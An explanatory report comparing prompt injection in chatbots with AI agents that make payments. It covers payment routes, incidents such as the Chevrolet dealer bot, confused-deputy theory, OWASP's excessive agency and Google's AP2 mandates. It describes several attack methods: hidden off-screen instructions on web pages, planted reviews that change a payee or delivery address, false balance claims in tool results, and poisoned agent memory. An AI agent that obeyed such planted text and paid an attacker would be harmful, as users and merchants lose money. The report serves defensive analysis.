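# Security risks of AI agents that can pay, compared with prompt injection in chatbots

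## Prompt injection, function calling and how an agent pays

A payment agent is a language model inside a program that lets it call functions to buy, pay, book or refund. A chatbot is a language model that produces text for a person to read and cannot act on other systems. Attackers can manipulate both through prompt injection, which is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. Prompt injection makes a chatbot produce bad text, but it can make a payment agent transfer money to a stranger's account or have a parcel sent to a stranger's address. During 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all offered shoppers some way to buy through an AI assistant, so the comparison now matters to ordinary consumers as well as researchers.

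In *SoK*, a systematisation of published knowledge about agents in commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "advisory agent" for a chatbot that gives financial advice but cannot execute transactions, and "co-pilot system" for a trading tool that waits for a human to confirm. They reserve "autonomous financial agent" for software that holds payment instruments and plans and executes transactions without needing approval for each one. A shopping assistant that asks its user to confirm every order falls outside this definition, but it is still a payment agent because a model fills in the details of the payment that the user confirms.

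### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The program around the model builds this sequence, called the context, by joining the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, and any material the task calls for, such as an email or a web page. Markers label each piece, and developers train models to give more weight to the operator's and the user's words than to the rest. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the training makes some continuations less likely without ruling them out.

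*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. It contrasts this with SQL injection, an older flaw. Web developers used to build database commands by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the language in which programs query databases, so a visitor could type a "username" that the database ran as a command. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the value separately, so that the database engine never interprets the value as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, so David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection.

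He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its privileges on behalf of a party that lacks them. The description fits a payment agent closely, because the agent has access to the user's means of payment and the attacker doesn't. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, part of the specification of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, likewise assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

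Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published in September 2022, one day after Riley Goodside published examples of the attack. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained a competing instruction, which the model followed instead of translating. The same thing happened when a longer prompt warned that the passage might contain tricks. Willison traced the weakness to developers' practice of building prompts by joining strings, and at first he hoped for an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had these separate inputs and was still vulnerable. By April 2023, Willison considered such a fix extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

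The early incidents were embarrassing but cost little money. A recruitment startup connected GPT-3 to a Twitter account that answered posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to publish its hidden instructions and a threat of political violence. These were direct injections, in which the attacker talks to the model. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in a page, listing, email or tool result that the model reads later, and needs no access to the system. The term goes back to the February 2023 paper *Not what you've signed up for*. One of its demonstrations placed an injected passage in the middle of a full Wikipedia article for a search application built on GPT-4 to read.

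David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV so that a recruiter's model recommends an interview. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man lists web pages, documents, emails and support tickets as places where such text can appear. The trade publication SC Media describes a web page whose styling code moved a block of instructions off the edge of the screen, where an agent would still read it but a human visitor would not see it.

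### One purchase, from request to receipt

Function calling turns a text generator into a payment agent. The operator's program gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a set of arguments. When the model outputs a function name with arguments, ordinary software reads that output and runs the function. The model never connects to a bank or a shop by itself. Many programs now make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside tools and data.

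Suppose a user writes, "Find me a desk lamp under 40 dollars with good reviews and buy it." The program combines this request with the operator's instructions, the list of functions and perhaps a stored profile with the user's address. If another company supplies one of the tools, the context already contains third-party text before the user types anything, because that company wrote the tool's description.

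The model then emits a search call. The program runs the search and adds the resulting titles, descriptions, prices and reviews to the model's context. This step brings in the most third-party text, since sellers, reviewers and advertisers wrote nearly all of the results. If the agent then opens a product page, the page's text is added too, including any text that the styling hides from people.

The agent then chooses a lamp without reading any new text. The model writes a comparison and picks a product, and every earlier token can influence that output, whoever wrote it. A truthful product description and a planted instruction therefore influence the choice through the same mechanism. A filter cannot simply remove the sellers' text, because the agent needs it to compare the lamps.

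The model now emits the call that spends money. Its arguments are the payload. An invented example, with the function's name on top, might look like this:

```json
{
  "function": "submit_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "harrow-lighting-4821",
    "amount": "34.50",
    "currency": "USD",
    "item": "Desk lamp, brass, LED",
    "delivery_address": "14 Alder Street, Dayton, OH 45402",
    "retry_key": "order-7f3a-0291"
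  }
}
```

The payee, the amount and the item all come from text that outsiders wrote. The address should come from the user's profile, but the model generates it token by token like the other fields, so a planted instruction can alter it. If the connection drops and the program sends the same call again, the payment provider recognises the retry key and charges only once. A call with a new key is a new payment, even if the other details are the same.

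Ordinary software then checks that no field is missing and that the amount is a number, and passes the payment on. The payload doesn't record where a value came from, so "harrow-lighting-4821" looks the same whether the model took it from the listing that best matched the request or from a sentence that an attacker hid in a review. Operators can add an authorisation check here, which is software outside the model that allows or denies a call by fixed rules, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted payees. Many systems also pause here to ask the user to confirm.

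Finally, the program adds the result of the payment to the context, including a status, an order number and often a message from the shop. Because the merchant writes the confirmation, third-party text enters the context again, and it may still be there when the agent tracks the delivery or buys something else. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) points out that a user's approval of a payment does not mean the merchant has accepted the order; the user still needs the merchant's confirmation. An agent that receives no clear confirmation may try again, and the retry key then determines whether the user is charged once or twice.

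### Four ways to pay

The oldest way for an agent to pay is through the web browser. The agent operates a shop's pages as a person would, clicking through the checkout and filling in card details that the user has saved. The great advantage is that merchants don't have to build anything for this. The drawbacks are that the agent reads whole pages of other people's text before it pays, and that an ordinary card number works at any shop that accepts the card. TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free* describes this kind of browsing in a hands-on test of Tasks, the mode in which Google's Gemini assistant carries out errands. Tasks could search retailers' websites for current offers and go through checkout once the user had approved. It also found the order for a sweater in the reviewer's email, read the shop's returns policy and prepared the return form, then asked before submitting it.

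A second route is a checkout interface that the merchant offers to agents, through which the agent's program exchanges structured messages with the shop without having to navigate its pages. Google released its version, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), in January 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Announces AI Mode Checkout Protocol, Business Agent*, Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and the shopper pays through Google Pay with card and shipping details from Google Wallet. The retailer remains the seller of record. Such an interface reduces the stray text the agent encounters between choosing a product and paying for it, but doesn't filter the product descriptions that shaped the choice.

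The third route replaces the card number with a scoped token, a substitute credential with limits on its use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes one such system, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user first stores a card in the wallet. When the agent is ready to buy, it shows the order, its price and the card to be charged, and the user must pass a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan, to approve the purchase. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains that the payment network issues the token only after this approval. The token has its own number, security code and expiry date, and it charges the real card without revealing that card's number to the agent or the merchant. This is a sound defence against theft of the card details. It helps less when a manipulated agent presents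 a plausible but wrong order, because the network will issue a genuine token for that order if the user approves it.

The fourth route, x402, needs no card. The agent controls a wallet, usually filled with a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer ties its value to a currency such as the dollar. The name refers to status code 402, "Payment Required", in HTTP, the protocol through which browsers and servers communicate. In the sequence Mao and colleagues describe, the agent requests a resource, such as a data feed, and the server replies with code 402 and machine-readable payment instructions. The agent's software then pays and repeats the request, and the server delivers the resource. The agent needs no account with the seller, and no human has to approve the payment. The payment instructions are therefore third-party data, because the seller's server specifies how much the agent should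 send and where.

In practice, companies combine these routes. ChatGPT Wallet puts a token through a shop's existing checkout. Gemini can sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords, and it pays with Visa and Mastercard tokens under the Agent Payments Protocol, according to Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*. The protocol also records the user's authorisation in cryptographically signed mandates. It is therefore useful to assess separately how much outside text a product's agent reads before it pays and how much its credential can buy if the payload is wrong.

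### Deployment in late 2026

The first large attempt at in-chat purchasing was OpenAI's Instant Checkout, introduced in September 2025, which put a "Buy" button inside ChatGPT. OpenAI said at the time that the user confirmed the order and the merchant handled payment and fulfilment. By March 2026 the company had withdrawn Instant Checkout and returned checkout to the retailers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is turning into a shopping platform* reports that the first version lacked the flexibility retailers needed and that OpenAI had to connect some merchants by hand. *Google rolls out in-chat purchase option in Gemini app, AI Mode* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Microsoft's Copilot already offered in-chat purchasing to US users through PayPal, Stripe and Shopify, and that the search assistant Perplexity had a PayPal checkout.

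*Google launches Universal Cart in the US, with checkout built into Search* (Constantin, 2026) describes a cart that holds items from several retailers, takes payment through Google Pay and has been open to US shoppers since mid-October. Google began rolling out checkout to Canadian shoppers in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, on 4 November, according to the Polish news report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026). AI Mode checkout had also reached Australia and India by 1 December, according to *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026).

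Google's wider agent followed on 17 November. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, distinguishes the free task mode from the payment and calling functions, which start in the US. The article adds that, according to Google, the agent still makes mistakes and sometimes hands the final click back to the user. The calling function adds an unusual source of third-party input, because Gemini phones businesses and processes the words of whoever answers.

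| System | Means of payment | Approval | Availability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | Card token at an existing checkout | User approves every purchase | From 13 November 2026, US ChatGPT Pro subscribers aged 18 or over with eligible US cards | OpenAI; Help Net Security |
| Gemini Tasks | Google Pay with Visa and Mastercard tokens | User approves checkout and can set a spending cap | Task mode free in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India; payments start in the US | Google; TechRadar; Rijo |
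| Checkout in Google AI Mode | Google Pay through a merchant interface (UCP) | User checks out | US, Canada, Australia and India | Schwartz; *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* |
| x402 | Wallet, usually holding a stablecoin | None needed for each payment | Early adopters, with Coinbase the first, as of early 2026; not yet standardised | Mao and colleagues |

OpenAI and Google sell the products they describe, so their pages are good evidence of what is available but weaker evidence of how safe it is. Research in this field also goes out of date quickly. Mao and colleagues classed the Agent Payments Protocol, as of early 2026, as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation, but in November Google put it into the Gemini app. Of the agent-payment protocols they examined, Mao and colleagues considered the Machine Payments Protocol the most operationally mature.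 It is a relative of x402 from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo.

ChatGPT Wallet launched as a human-present system, in which the user approves the final purchase. In a human-not-present system, the user sets limits beforehand and the agent buys without further approval. The companies involved intend to move toward the second kind. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported plans for spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval rules, intended for purchases that users no longer check out by hand. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* says that OpenAI expects users eventually to pre-approve purchases by amount, category or period.

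Walmart announced something similar on 21 October, according to *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. Each agent would have its own profile on the customer's account. The customer would approve every purchase by default, but could let the agent spend up to a limit, such as 50, 100 or 200 dollars. Agents would receive no card data and could not change the payment method. Shoppers may be slower to give up approving purchases. In a survey by Okta, which sells identity software, only 31 per cent of respondents would allow an agent to complete a purchase unchecked.

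Such a limit is more reliable when a payment network or an authorisation check enforces it, because either can apply the cap whatever the model outputs. If the cap appears only in the model's instructions, the model processes it as text along with the rest of its input.

Merchants also affect how widely agents can make purchases. Help Net Security notes that shops that set up their defences to stop automated checkout must now distinguish wanted bots from unwanted ones, and that their fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases by agents. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse agent.

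Merchants also run their own agents. Google's Business Agent, which went live in January 2026 with Lowe's, Reebok and other retailers, lets shoppers chat with a brand in search results. At launch it answered product questions, and Search Engine Journal reported that Google planned to add purchases. An agent that a merchant connects to its booking or refund functions works the same way as the buyer's agent above, except that the payload specifies a reservation or a refund amount and the money at risk is the merchant's. Its users are members of the public, so an attacker can use direct injection without planting text anywhere.

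## What changes when a manipulated output is a payment and not a text

Merchants let the public talk to chatbots before they let those chatbots sell or refund anything. In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based sales chatbot on its website. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* recounts that a programmer named White got it to write computer code, and his screenshots attracted strangers who tried their own tricks. One visitor manipulated the bot into agreeing with any statement, according to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*, and got it to accept one dollar for a 2024 Tahoe SUV. The bot called this "a legally binding offer". The dealer did not honor the sale, and Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that it dropped the chatbot.

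Air Canada lost money over a chatbot's answer, although nobody had attacked the system. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later told him that Air Canada did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled in his favour. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence. The case shows that a company can owe money for what its chatbot tells a customer, but it is not evidence about prompt injection.

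In both cases, a person had to act on the text before any money could move. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer when he bought tickets, and the dealer could refuse to hand over the car. If the dealer had connected its bot to a function that accepts orders, ordinary software would have processed a one-dollar sale unless a rule rejected the price.

Text can also leak data. The security company PromptArmor reported a way to extract data from private channels through Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace messaging service. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) ranked list of risks, cites the report. A leak of this general kind needs no payment or email function if the program around the model displays links or images. A manipulated model can write private text into a web address, and the text is sent out when the user clicks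 the link or the browser fetches the image.

### Chatbot and payment agent, point by point

An attacker who manipulates a chatbot obtains text, which might then be used to embarrass the operator or send a reader to a fraudulent website. A payment agent can hand over money or goods directly, which is why Mao and colleagues describe injection against financial agents as potentially "economically motivated". The attacker still needs somewhere to receive the proceeds. Taking card payments requires a merchant account, which payment companies open only after some checks, but anyone can create a stablecoin wallet. A dishonest seller who just wants more orders already has a merchant account.

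Largely the same people can attack either system, because all they need is to get text in front of the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) assumes an adversary who "controls content, not code", meaning someone who can write a product description or an email but cannot change the agent's software, tools or rules. *Silent Egress* (2026), which studies agents that leak data through web requests, points out that an attacker can influence such a request without knowing its format, because the model composes it. The same should hold for payments, since a planted sentence can name a payee in plain English and the model will put the name in the right field. A customer who manipulates a merchant's support chatbot mostly changes what appears on his own screen, but if the bot can issue refunds, he can take the merchant's money.

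Whether an attacker must also deceive a person depends on how much the agent may do alone. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy. At Level 0, the model gives advice and humans take every action. At Level 1, the agent executes types of transaction that humans have approved in advance, within strict limits, and humans decide the exceptions. At Level 2, the agent carries out a broad range of transactions under a policy, and humans review them periodically. At Level 3, humans set only goals and constraints. An attacker must deceive both the model and the human reading its advice at Level 0, but only the model at Levels 2 and 3.

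A shopping assistant that asks its user to approve each order falls between Levels 0 and 1. The user can still stop a bad purchase, but is in a weaker position than someone reading a chatbot's advice. The user expects a payment screen after asking for a purchase, and a wrong order can look much like the right one.

Payment agents also act faster and on a larger scale. A person who reads bad advice may wait a day, ask a friend or forget about it, while an agent can pay seconds after it reads the page. In an invented example, models read a poisoned page 100,000 times and obey the planted instruction 0.5 per cent of the time. That rate is an assumption, because measured success rates vary widely. The attacker gets 500 misleading answers if the models are chatbots, or 500 payments if they are payment agents that need no approval. Those payments cost users 2,500 dollars in total at 5 dollars each,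 or 100,000 dollars if every payment reaches a cap of 200 dollars.

The calculation can be written as

loss = readings × obedience rate × share of people who go along × amount.

An agent that pays without approval can send money to an attacker without any user having to agree. If manipulated agents sent 200 dollars from each of 500 users, the loss would be 100,000 dollars. If a chatbot gave those users bad advice instead and one in ten followed it and sent 200 dollars, the loss would be 10,000 dollars. The loss would be the same if the agents needed approval and one in ten users approved the wrong order. An approval step therefore reduces losses only to the extent that users notice and reject wrong orders.

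A cap on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments, unless it also covers the daily or monthly total. Small payments, such as 5 dollars, matter because people are less likely to question them, and some real attackers have asked for small amounts.

With both systems, some harm can be reversed and some cannot. A chatbot's operator can correct a wrong answer before anyone acts on it, but nobody can recall leaked private data. A card payment may be refundable, depending on how the law and the card scheme's rules classify it. A stablecoin transfer is usually final once the network settles it, unless the recipient chooses to return the money. If a shop refunds an order delivered to a thief's address, it loses the goods as well.

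A manipulated payment can also be harder to notice than manipulated text. The Chevrolet bot's answer was obviously absurd, and screenshots of it spread within days. A wrong payment appears on a statement as an ordinary purchase, made with a valid credential by software the user had authorised. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann argues that manipulation can happen before the decision to buy, so the transaction still looks fully authorised and compliant with policy. Kossmann is chief technology officer of Chargebacks911, a company with a commercial interest in payment disputes.

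A payment leaves a record of the payee, amount and time, while bad advice may leave no trace outside the conversation. David C recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, and the early failures can expose it. Tracing the cause is harder if the agent has a long-term memory. Mao and colleagues describe attacks that plant false "experiences" in this memory that can influence transactions in later sessions. A user who questions a purchase in June may then have to look for a page the agent read in April.

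### Confused deputies

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* calls it "a nearly true story". Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operating system also let the compiler write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which held the company's billing file too. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

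The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the user did not. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. He proposes a "capability", a single object that identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output. A user without access to the billing file could not have provided a capability for it.

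Writers on AI agents use "confused deputy" in two senses. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) stays close to Hardy's. An agent is a confused deputy when, at a user's request, it uses a resource that it is permitted to use but the user is not. The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent, unlike the employee, can read the personnel database. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the term more broadly, to cover cases where injected content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal.

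The narrow definition covers a hotel guest who talks the hotel's agent into a refund the guest has no right to order, but not a shopping agent that pays a stranger because of a planted review. The shopping agent's user was entitled to make that payment but never wanted to. *Silent Egress* draws the same distinction between traditional cases, where the doubt is about which party the deputy serves, and cases with a language model, where it is about what the user intended.

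One possible remedy is a payment token that works for only one payee and one amount. It resembles Hardy's capability because it ties the permission to a particular use. But in Hardy's design the user chooses the file, whereas a shopping agent often chooses the payee itself, so the token may be tied to the wrong payee. David C accepts that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but doubts they can fix this one.

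### Excessive agency

Excessive agency, as OWASP defines it, is a vulnerability in the design of the system around the model. It lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the output. The same vulnerability can therefore cause harm whether the model invents a fact or obeys an attacker. OWASP attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and often to more than one of these.

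A developer might give an assistant that summarises a user's email a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email could then make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this with a plugin that can only read mail, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send".

The same analysis applies to shopping agents. An agent that only compares prices has excessive functionality if it can also pay. OWASP notes that an agent that recommends products may need only read access to a table of products. An agent asked to buy one lamp has excessive permissions if its stored card number works in any shop. An agent that pays 900 dollars without asking anyone has excessive autonomy. If an agent is supposed to pay, however, the developer can't remove the payment function and can only narrow what it accepts.

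In the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, while prompt injection stayed first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers had seldom tried.

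The evidence for excessive agency seems firmer. Michael Bargury of Zenity calls it the risk on which experts' judgement and the incident record agree most clearly, in the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). Zenity backs the project and sells security for agents. The list also covers every kind of application built on language models, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much money payment agents have lost.

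### Three ways for a payment to go wrong

Suppose the user from the earlier example wants a desk lamp for under 40 dollars. An attack can make the agent issue a payment call the user didn't want, alter the arguments of a call the user did want, or steer the agent to choose a particular lamp and then pay for it with a correct call. These unintended payments leave different evidence and require different checks.

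An unwanted call is a payment made when the task required none. For example, a user asks only for a comparison of lamps, and a planted instruction makes the agent buy one. The operator can prevent this by withholding the payment function until the user asks to buy something. Prevention is harder when the user has asked for a payment only if some condition holds, as in an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026). A structured field in the tool's result gives the true balance, 100.0, but an attacker has written a contradictory claim into the free-text description beside it. If the agent relies on the description, it makes the transfer and appears to be doing what the user asked.

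With altered arguments, the user wanted to pay, but a detail of the payment has changed. The agent buys the right lamp but sends it to the attacker's address, or pays the right amount to the wrong account. Software can often catch this by comparing the payload with a record the model cannot change, such as the user's stored address. Payment details can also be wrong without an attacker. Mao and colleagues point out that an agent can reason correctly about a transaction and still encode it wrongly, for instance by converting units incorrectly.

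False information can change the payee too. In another scenario from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, the user asks an agent to find the client who made the largest single payment and send that client a rebate. The attacker plants a statement that the earlier data is corrupt and that a different client paid the most. A filter that looks for commands may miss this text because it contains no command to send money. A check on whether the action matches the user's request may also allow the payment, since the user did ask for a rebate to the largest payer.

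When an attacker steers the agent's choice of product, there is even less to detect. The agent buys a real lamp from a real shop at the listed price and has it sent to the user's home, so no field in the payload is wrong. The attacker influenced only the agent's comparison of lamps, and another lamp would have suited the user better. To find the fault, someone would have to reconstruct which lamps the agent saw and why it preferred this one. The loss is also hard to measure, since the user received something for the money. A seller can steer the choice with a planted instruction or with a flattering but false description, though the second is hardly prompt injection.

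### What a changed field does

The payload of a single purchase has several fields worth attacking. The earlier example had no recurrence field, which a subscription would add.

| Field | Effect of a changed value | What software can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The money goes to another account. In a refund, this field is the refund's destination. | The shop's verified account, or a list of permitted payees |
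| Amount | The user pays more than the quoted price. A merchant's agent may charge too little or refund too much. | The price at checkout, the original payment, or a cap |
| Item | The user receives another product, version or quantity, perhaps from the same shop at the same price. | The user's request, which often describes a need and not one exact product |
| Delivery address | The user pays and someone else receives the goods. | The addresses in the user's profile |
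| Recurrence | A single purchase becomes a subscription, and charges continue after the task has ended. | Whether the user asked for a subscription |
| Retry key | A new key on a repeated call causes a second charge. An old key on a new order can make the provider treat the order as a repeat and ignore it. | A key that the program generates once for each order |

Checking one field of a payment does not protect the others. A list of permitted payees does not stop an attacker from having a reputable shop's goods sent to his own address. A cap of 200 dollars per payment does not stop a subscription at 5 dollars a month, which costs 120 dollars over two years. The item is the hardest field to check, because a request for "a desk lamp with good reviews" fits hundreds of products.

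Even a simple cap needs careful programming. Mellafe Zuvic found that a prototype of his control accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount. Computers treat any greater-than comparison with that value as false, so a rule that rejected amounts greater than the cap let it through. He changed the rule to require a finite number within the permitted range.

To see what common developer tools check by default, Mellafe Zuvic also read the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. All three let a developer restrict which functions an agent can call, but by default none checked the values in each call against a fixed policy and refused calls that failed.

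In the Stripe toolkit, the developer can also limit what the access key permits, but within those limits the public code passes on the amount, currency and customer that the model supplies. The audit covers particular versions of the code, and Mellafe Zuvic makes no claim about checks Stripe may run on its own servers. He is also promoting a control that fills the gap he reports, but other people can inspect the same code, and his finding is only that developers who want these checks have to add them.

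### A new kind of risk, or the same flaw

Mao and colleagues argue that agents at Levels 2 and 3 bring "qualitatively new risks" that supervised systems do not have. In the OWASP announcement, Rick Caccia, chief executive of the security company WitnessAI, similarly describes a shift from what a model can say to what a system can do. David C, by contrast, argues that adding tools leaves the underlying weakness the same but raises the potential impact to the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them.

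David C's account is better for unwanted calls and altered arguments. A planted sentence that makes a chatbot recommend a fraudulent shop can also make an agent pay that shop. If the operator removes the payment function, the same attack produces only a bad recommendation. Mao and colleagues cite delegated payment schemes for software agents that predate language models. They consider the combination of autonomous payment with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and natural-language attacks new.

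Tools bring additional weaknesses. Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant from three cooperating agents, one of which could buy and sell shares. The group demonstrated nine attacks on two versions of the assistant, each built with a different framework. Some attacks exploited ordinary software flaws in the tools, which the attacker reached through the agent. In one, the agent passed a malicious database command to a vulnerable tool. In another, a tool returned a different customer's records because it did not check who was requesting them. Unit 42 also found that some attacks worked without prompt injection because the agent's instructions were loosely written. Although the assistant could trade, the nine attacks targeted information, credentials and access, so they provide little direct evidence about theft through payments.

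The strongest argument that agents pose a new kind of risk involves many of them acting at once. Mao and colleagues describe trading agents built on similar models that react to the same false signal in the same way. Each agent may stay within its own limits while their combined trades move the market, so checks on individual agents would not prevent it. Chatbots could give thousands of investors the same bad advice, but the investors would act at different times and some would ignore it. The difference is one of speed and degree, but at a large enough scale it calls for market-wide controls, such as a temporary halt to trading.

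Sellers have always tried to influence buyers, and an exaggerated product description that steers a purchase exploits no flaw in the agent's software. But the model now makes a judgement that the shopper used to make, possibly with no one looking at the result.

An operator can check a payment agent's payee against a list, but has no simple rule for deciding whether a chatbot's paragraph is misleading. Payment agents therefore give defenders a point of control that chatbots lack. David C advises developers to concentrate on fixed limits outside the model, whereas someone who sees the problem only as a bigger version of the chatbot's may keep trying to filter malicious text.

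Under a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose text it processes. A model that reads email from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. A shopping agent breaks this rule by design, because it reads sellers' text and then pays one of the sellers. To follow the rule, its operator would have to move the final payment decision from the model that read the text to the user, or to software that checks the payment details against the user's limits.

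## Threat models of agent payment protocols

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) moves the final payment decision out of the shopping agent's model. Either the user approves a finished cart, or ordinary software checks the cart against limits the user approved beforehand. Whether this is enough protection depends on what an attacker can do before that decision. Researchers study this with a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, which parts they can reach, what they could do there and what they would gain. It also states its assumptions, such as that nobody can forge a digital signature. A threat model helps designers find weaknesses before criminals do, but the attacks it lists are only possibilities and may never have been tried.

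Google announced AP2 in September 2025. Its original roadmap focused version 0.1 on card payments with the user present. Version 0.2 added human-not-present purchases in April 2026, but it still has a pre-release number (The Paypers, *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*). Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop it further (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026), so some of the details below may change.

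### Roles and mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products, builds the cart and makes the purchase. The merchant is responsible for the cart's items and prices. The credential provider supplies the means of payment, usually as a token for one purchase, and the merchant payment processor charges it. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what the agent proposes to buy and obtains the user's consent. One company can fill several or all of these roles.

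AP2 allows a language model to handle communication for any role except the trusted surface, which must run on ordinary code. Its threat model treats any role that uses a model as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code to perform every check on a mandate. Under this threat model, existing web security is sufficient if no model handles communication on either side.

There are two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items in a particular cart. The payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor that the agent may pay for that cart. Keeping them separate means each company sees only the information it needs.

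A shared hash ties the two mandates together. The merchant first signs a digital document that contains the cart. Software then computes the document's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the document. Both mandates contain this string, under different field names:

```text
checkout_hash = transaction_id = hash(merchant-signed cart)
```

Suppose a thief steals a payment mandate for a $34.50 lamp and presents it with a cart containing a $900 television. The television cart's hash differs from the lamp cart's, so the payment fails verification.

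### Purchases with and without the user present

In human-present mode, the purchase of the desk lamp would follow the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which means of payment are available and selects one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface. The trusted surface shows them to the user, checks the user's identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs them once the user consents.
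4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, who compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor verifies the payment mandate and its link to the cart. The processor and the merchant then return signed receipts.

In human-not-present mode, the user approves "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished cart. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a request to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below 100 dollars. The agent must first repeat the task to the user, who confirms it and passes an identity check. The open mandates also name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

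The user can then leave. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it drafts "closed" mandates for that cart and signs them with its own private key. The merchant and the credential provider receive the open and closed mandates and check that the purchase stays within the limits. If the merchant cannot tell whether the cart meets the user's needs, for example because the request named no exact product, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the cart. AP2 recommends giving open mandates the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task.

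### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed a document and that nobody has changed it since. In human-present mode, a successful check shows that a key the verifier trusts signed the mandates for this cart, and that the merchant signed the same cart. The trusted key may not be the user's, because AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key after the user consents on the trusted surface. The merchant and the credential provider then rely on the company to have obtained that consent.

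In AP2's human-not-present mode, the shopping agent drafts limits from the user's request. The user approves only those limits, and the agent signs the cart. The checks establish that the cart falls within the limits, but not that the limits match what the user asked for. AP2 does not specify how the agent should draft them.

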